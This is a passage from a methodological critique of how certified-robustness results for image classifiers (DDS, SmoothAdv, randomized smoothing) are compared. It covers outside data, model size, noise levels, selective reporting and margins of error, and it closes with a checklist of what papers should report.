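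The most permissive rule allows any public model. Carlini and colleagues' conclusion supports this approach, since they see an opportunity to "leverage the vast resources dedicated to training highly capable models" for robust classification. Someone choosing a system to use has little reason to care whether its accuracy comes from a better training loss or from millions of extra photographs. Hu and colleagues take a similar view of design choices. They sought the best overall combination for Lipschitz networks rather than limit themselves to choices suited to head-to-head comparisons.

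Under this rule, however, a research group can top a ranking by downloading a newer classifier, even if its method is no better. The benchmark may also overstate the benefit to users. Pretraining on web photographs helps with ImageNet because ImageNet consists of web photographs, but it may help much less with X-rays or factory images. A "public" model often has public weights but not public training data, so users may be unable to check the training images for copies of their own test set.

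Researchers who claim that their method is better need to compare it with others on equal data, but they need only disclose all the data they used if they claim to have the most robust available system. Carlini and colleagues support both claims on CIFAR-10, where they repeated their experiment with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They ran no such test on ImageNet, where their lead is largest.

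### Size, noise levels and selection

Even with equal data, the models would still differ in size. DDS uses 857 million parameters on ImageNet, while the ResNet-50 in most earlier work has about 26 million. On CIFAR-10 the numbers are 137 million and 1.7 million. Matching the parameter counts wouldn't necessarily make the comparison fair, because two networks of the same size can need very different amounts of training. For anyone running certification, the time to process one noisy copy is more useful than the parameter count.

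Training compute is harder to compare. In the SmoothAdv experiments, training one ImageNet network took between two and six days on four GPUs. DDS needs no further training, but only because other groups have already trained its two large networks. A user can reasonably ignore that earlier training, but a researcher who wants to know which approach makes better use of computation has to count it.

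The choice of noise levels also changes the ranking. Carlini and colleagues limited every method to σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. SmoothAdv's developers had also used σ = 0.12, which gave their best results at radius 0.25. Leaving it out lowers SmoothAdv's score at that radius from 73% to 67.4% without outside data, and from 80% to 74.9% with self-training. DDS certifies 76.7% at that radius, or 79.3% with fine-tuning, so its only clear lead on CIFAR-10 disappears when SmoothAdv's σ = 0.12 results are included. Leaving out σ = 0.12 may also have lowered DDS's accuracy, and testing DDS at that level would need no new training.

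Researchers can also gain an advantage by training many networks and reporting the best. The SmoothAdv paper reports the best score at each radius from 24 ImageNet networks and compares these with scores from Cohen and colleagues' three networks. Eight of the 24 used σ = 0.25, and seven of those eight certified between 52% and 56% of the 500 test images at radius 0.5. The headline result is the 56%. Some of the variation must be luck. If eight equally good networks were each tested on a separate set of 500 images, the best would beat the average by about three points. The real bias is smaller because all eight were tested on the same images, but choosing the network on separate validation images would remove it.

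On CIFAR-10, the published settings allow up to 640 combinations of noise level, attack and other choices. The test set has 10,000 images, so luck matters less than it would on a smaller one. The full tables are still useful because they include failures. At least three networks certified about 10% at every radius they could reach, which is the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Estimates of the compute the method requires should include those runs.

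Tests also differ in how many noisy copies they use. Someone who has saved the label of each of 100,000 copies can recompute the certificate from the first 10,000 and compare it with a test that used 10,000. Computing a certificate from more than 100,000 copies requires running the system again.

### How much a small test can show

According to Hu and colleagues, tests of randomized smoothing typically use 1% of the ImageNet validation photographs, or 500 images, while Lipschitz networks are fast enough for the full set. If p is the measured certified accuracy and n the number of test images, the usual 95% margin of error is

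1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table gives the margin in percentage points.

| Test images | Example | Score near 50% | Score near 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, ImageNet | ±9.8 | ±9.0 |
| 500 | SmoothAdv, ImageNet | ±4.4 | ±4.0 |
| 1,000 | DDS, ImageNet | ±3.1 | ±2.8 |
| 10,000 | Full CIFAR-10 test set | ±1.0 | ±0.9 |
| 50,000 | Full ImageNet validation set | ±0.4 | ±0.4 |

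Hedayatnia and colleagues' best ImageNet score at radius 0.5, 74%, is compatible with a true score from about 65% to 83%. That range includes the scores of the original DDS, the larger masked autoencoder and DiffSmooth, so their claim to the best results at every radius needs a larger test.

When two systems are tested on different images, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. DDS certified 71.1% of 1,000 images at radius 0.5, and SmoothAdv certified 56% of 500. The gap is 15.1 points with a margin of 5.2, so it can't be due to the choice of images. If two systems each certify about 70% of 500 images, the gap has to be larger than 5.7 points to exceed its margin.

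Testing both systems on the same images allows a more sensitive comparison, since only the images on which they disagree matter. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' test of 100 photographs, the network fine-tuned with adversarial noise certified six more at radius 0.5 than the one fine-tuned with random noise. The first network may have certified six photographs that the second missed, and the second none that the first missed. Equally good networks would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time. But if the first certified 12 that the second missed, and the second six that the first missed, equally good networks would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. The published totals are the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each image.

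Leads at several radii are not independent evidence that a method is better. An image certified at radius 1.0 with one noise level also counts as certified at every smaller radius with that noise level, so a lucky sample can raise the scores at several radii together.

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so reducing it takes much more compute. A margin of one point for a score near 70% requires about 8,100 photographs. If DDS needs eight minutes per ImageNet photograph, that is over 1,000 GPU-hours for one noise level. A group without that much compute can still use the same photographs as earlier work and publish the outcome for each one. These margins also leave out differences between training runs, which Altstidl and colleagues put at 0.5 to 1 point for their networks.

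### What a paper should report

A reader could check most of the comparisons above if every paper included the following:

- **Trained parts.** List every network that influenced the system, including tokenizers, filters, labelling networks and networks inside a loss function. Give the exact published weights, the number of parameters, the training images and whether they had labels or captions.
- **Generated images.** State how many there were, what data the generator learned from, and how the images were labelled and filtered.
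- **Overlap.** Describe how the authors searched the outside data for copies of test images, how many they found, and what the score is without them.
- **Equal-data result.** For any claim about a method, include a version without outside data or rerun the main competitors with the same pretrained classifier.
- **Selection.** Give the number of networks trained, including failed runs, and choose among them on images that are not in the test set.
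- **Noise levels.** Print a full row of scores for each σ, with the clean accuracy of that same system, as well as the best score at each radius.
- **Certification settings.** Give the number of noisy copies, the failure rate α and the confidence bound, and publish the vote counts.
- **Test images.** Identify the images, print the margin of error, and release the label and radius for each one. SmoothAdv's developers published their certification logs along with their code and networks.
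- **Abstentions.** Report them separately from wrong answers. In the SmoothAdv paper's CIFAR-10 comparison at radius 1.0, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 29.5% of images and SmoothAdv on 5.8%.
- **Cost.** Give the GPU-hours for any new training and the time to certify one image, with the type of GPU.
- **Copied scores.** Name the exact version of the system and its outside data, and mark any score that comes from a rerun with different networks.
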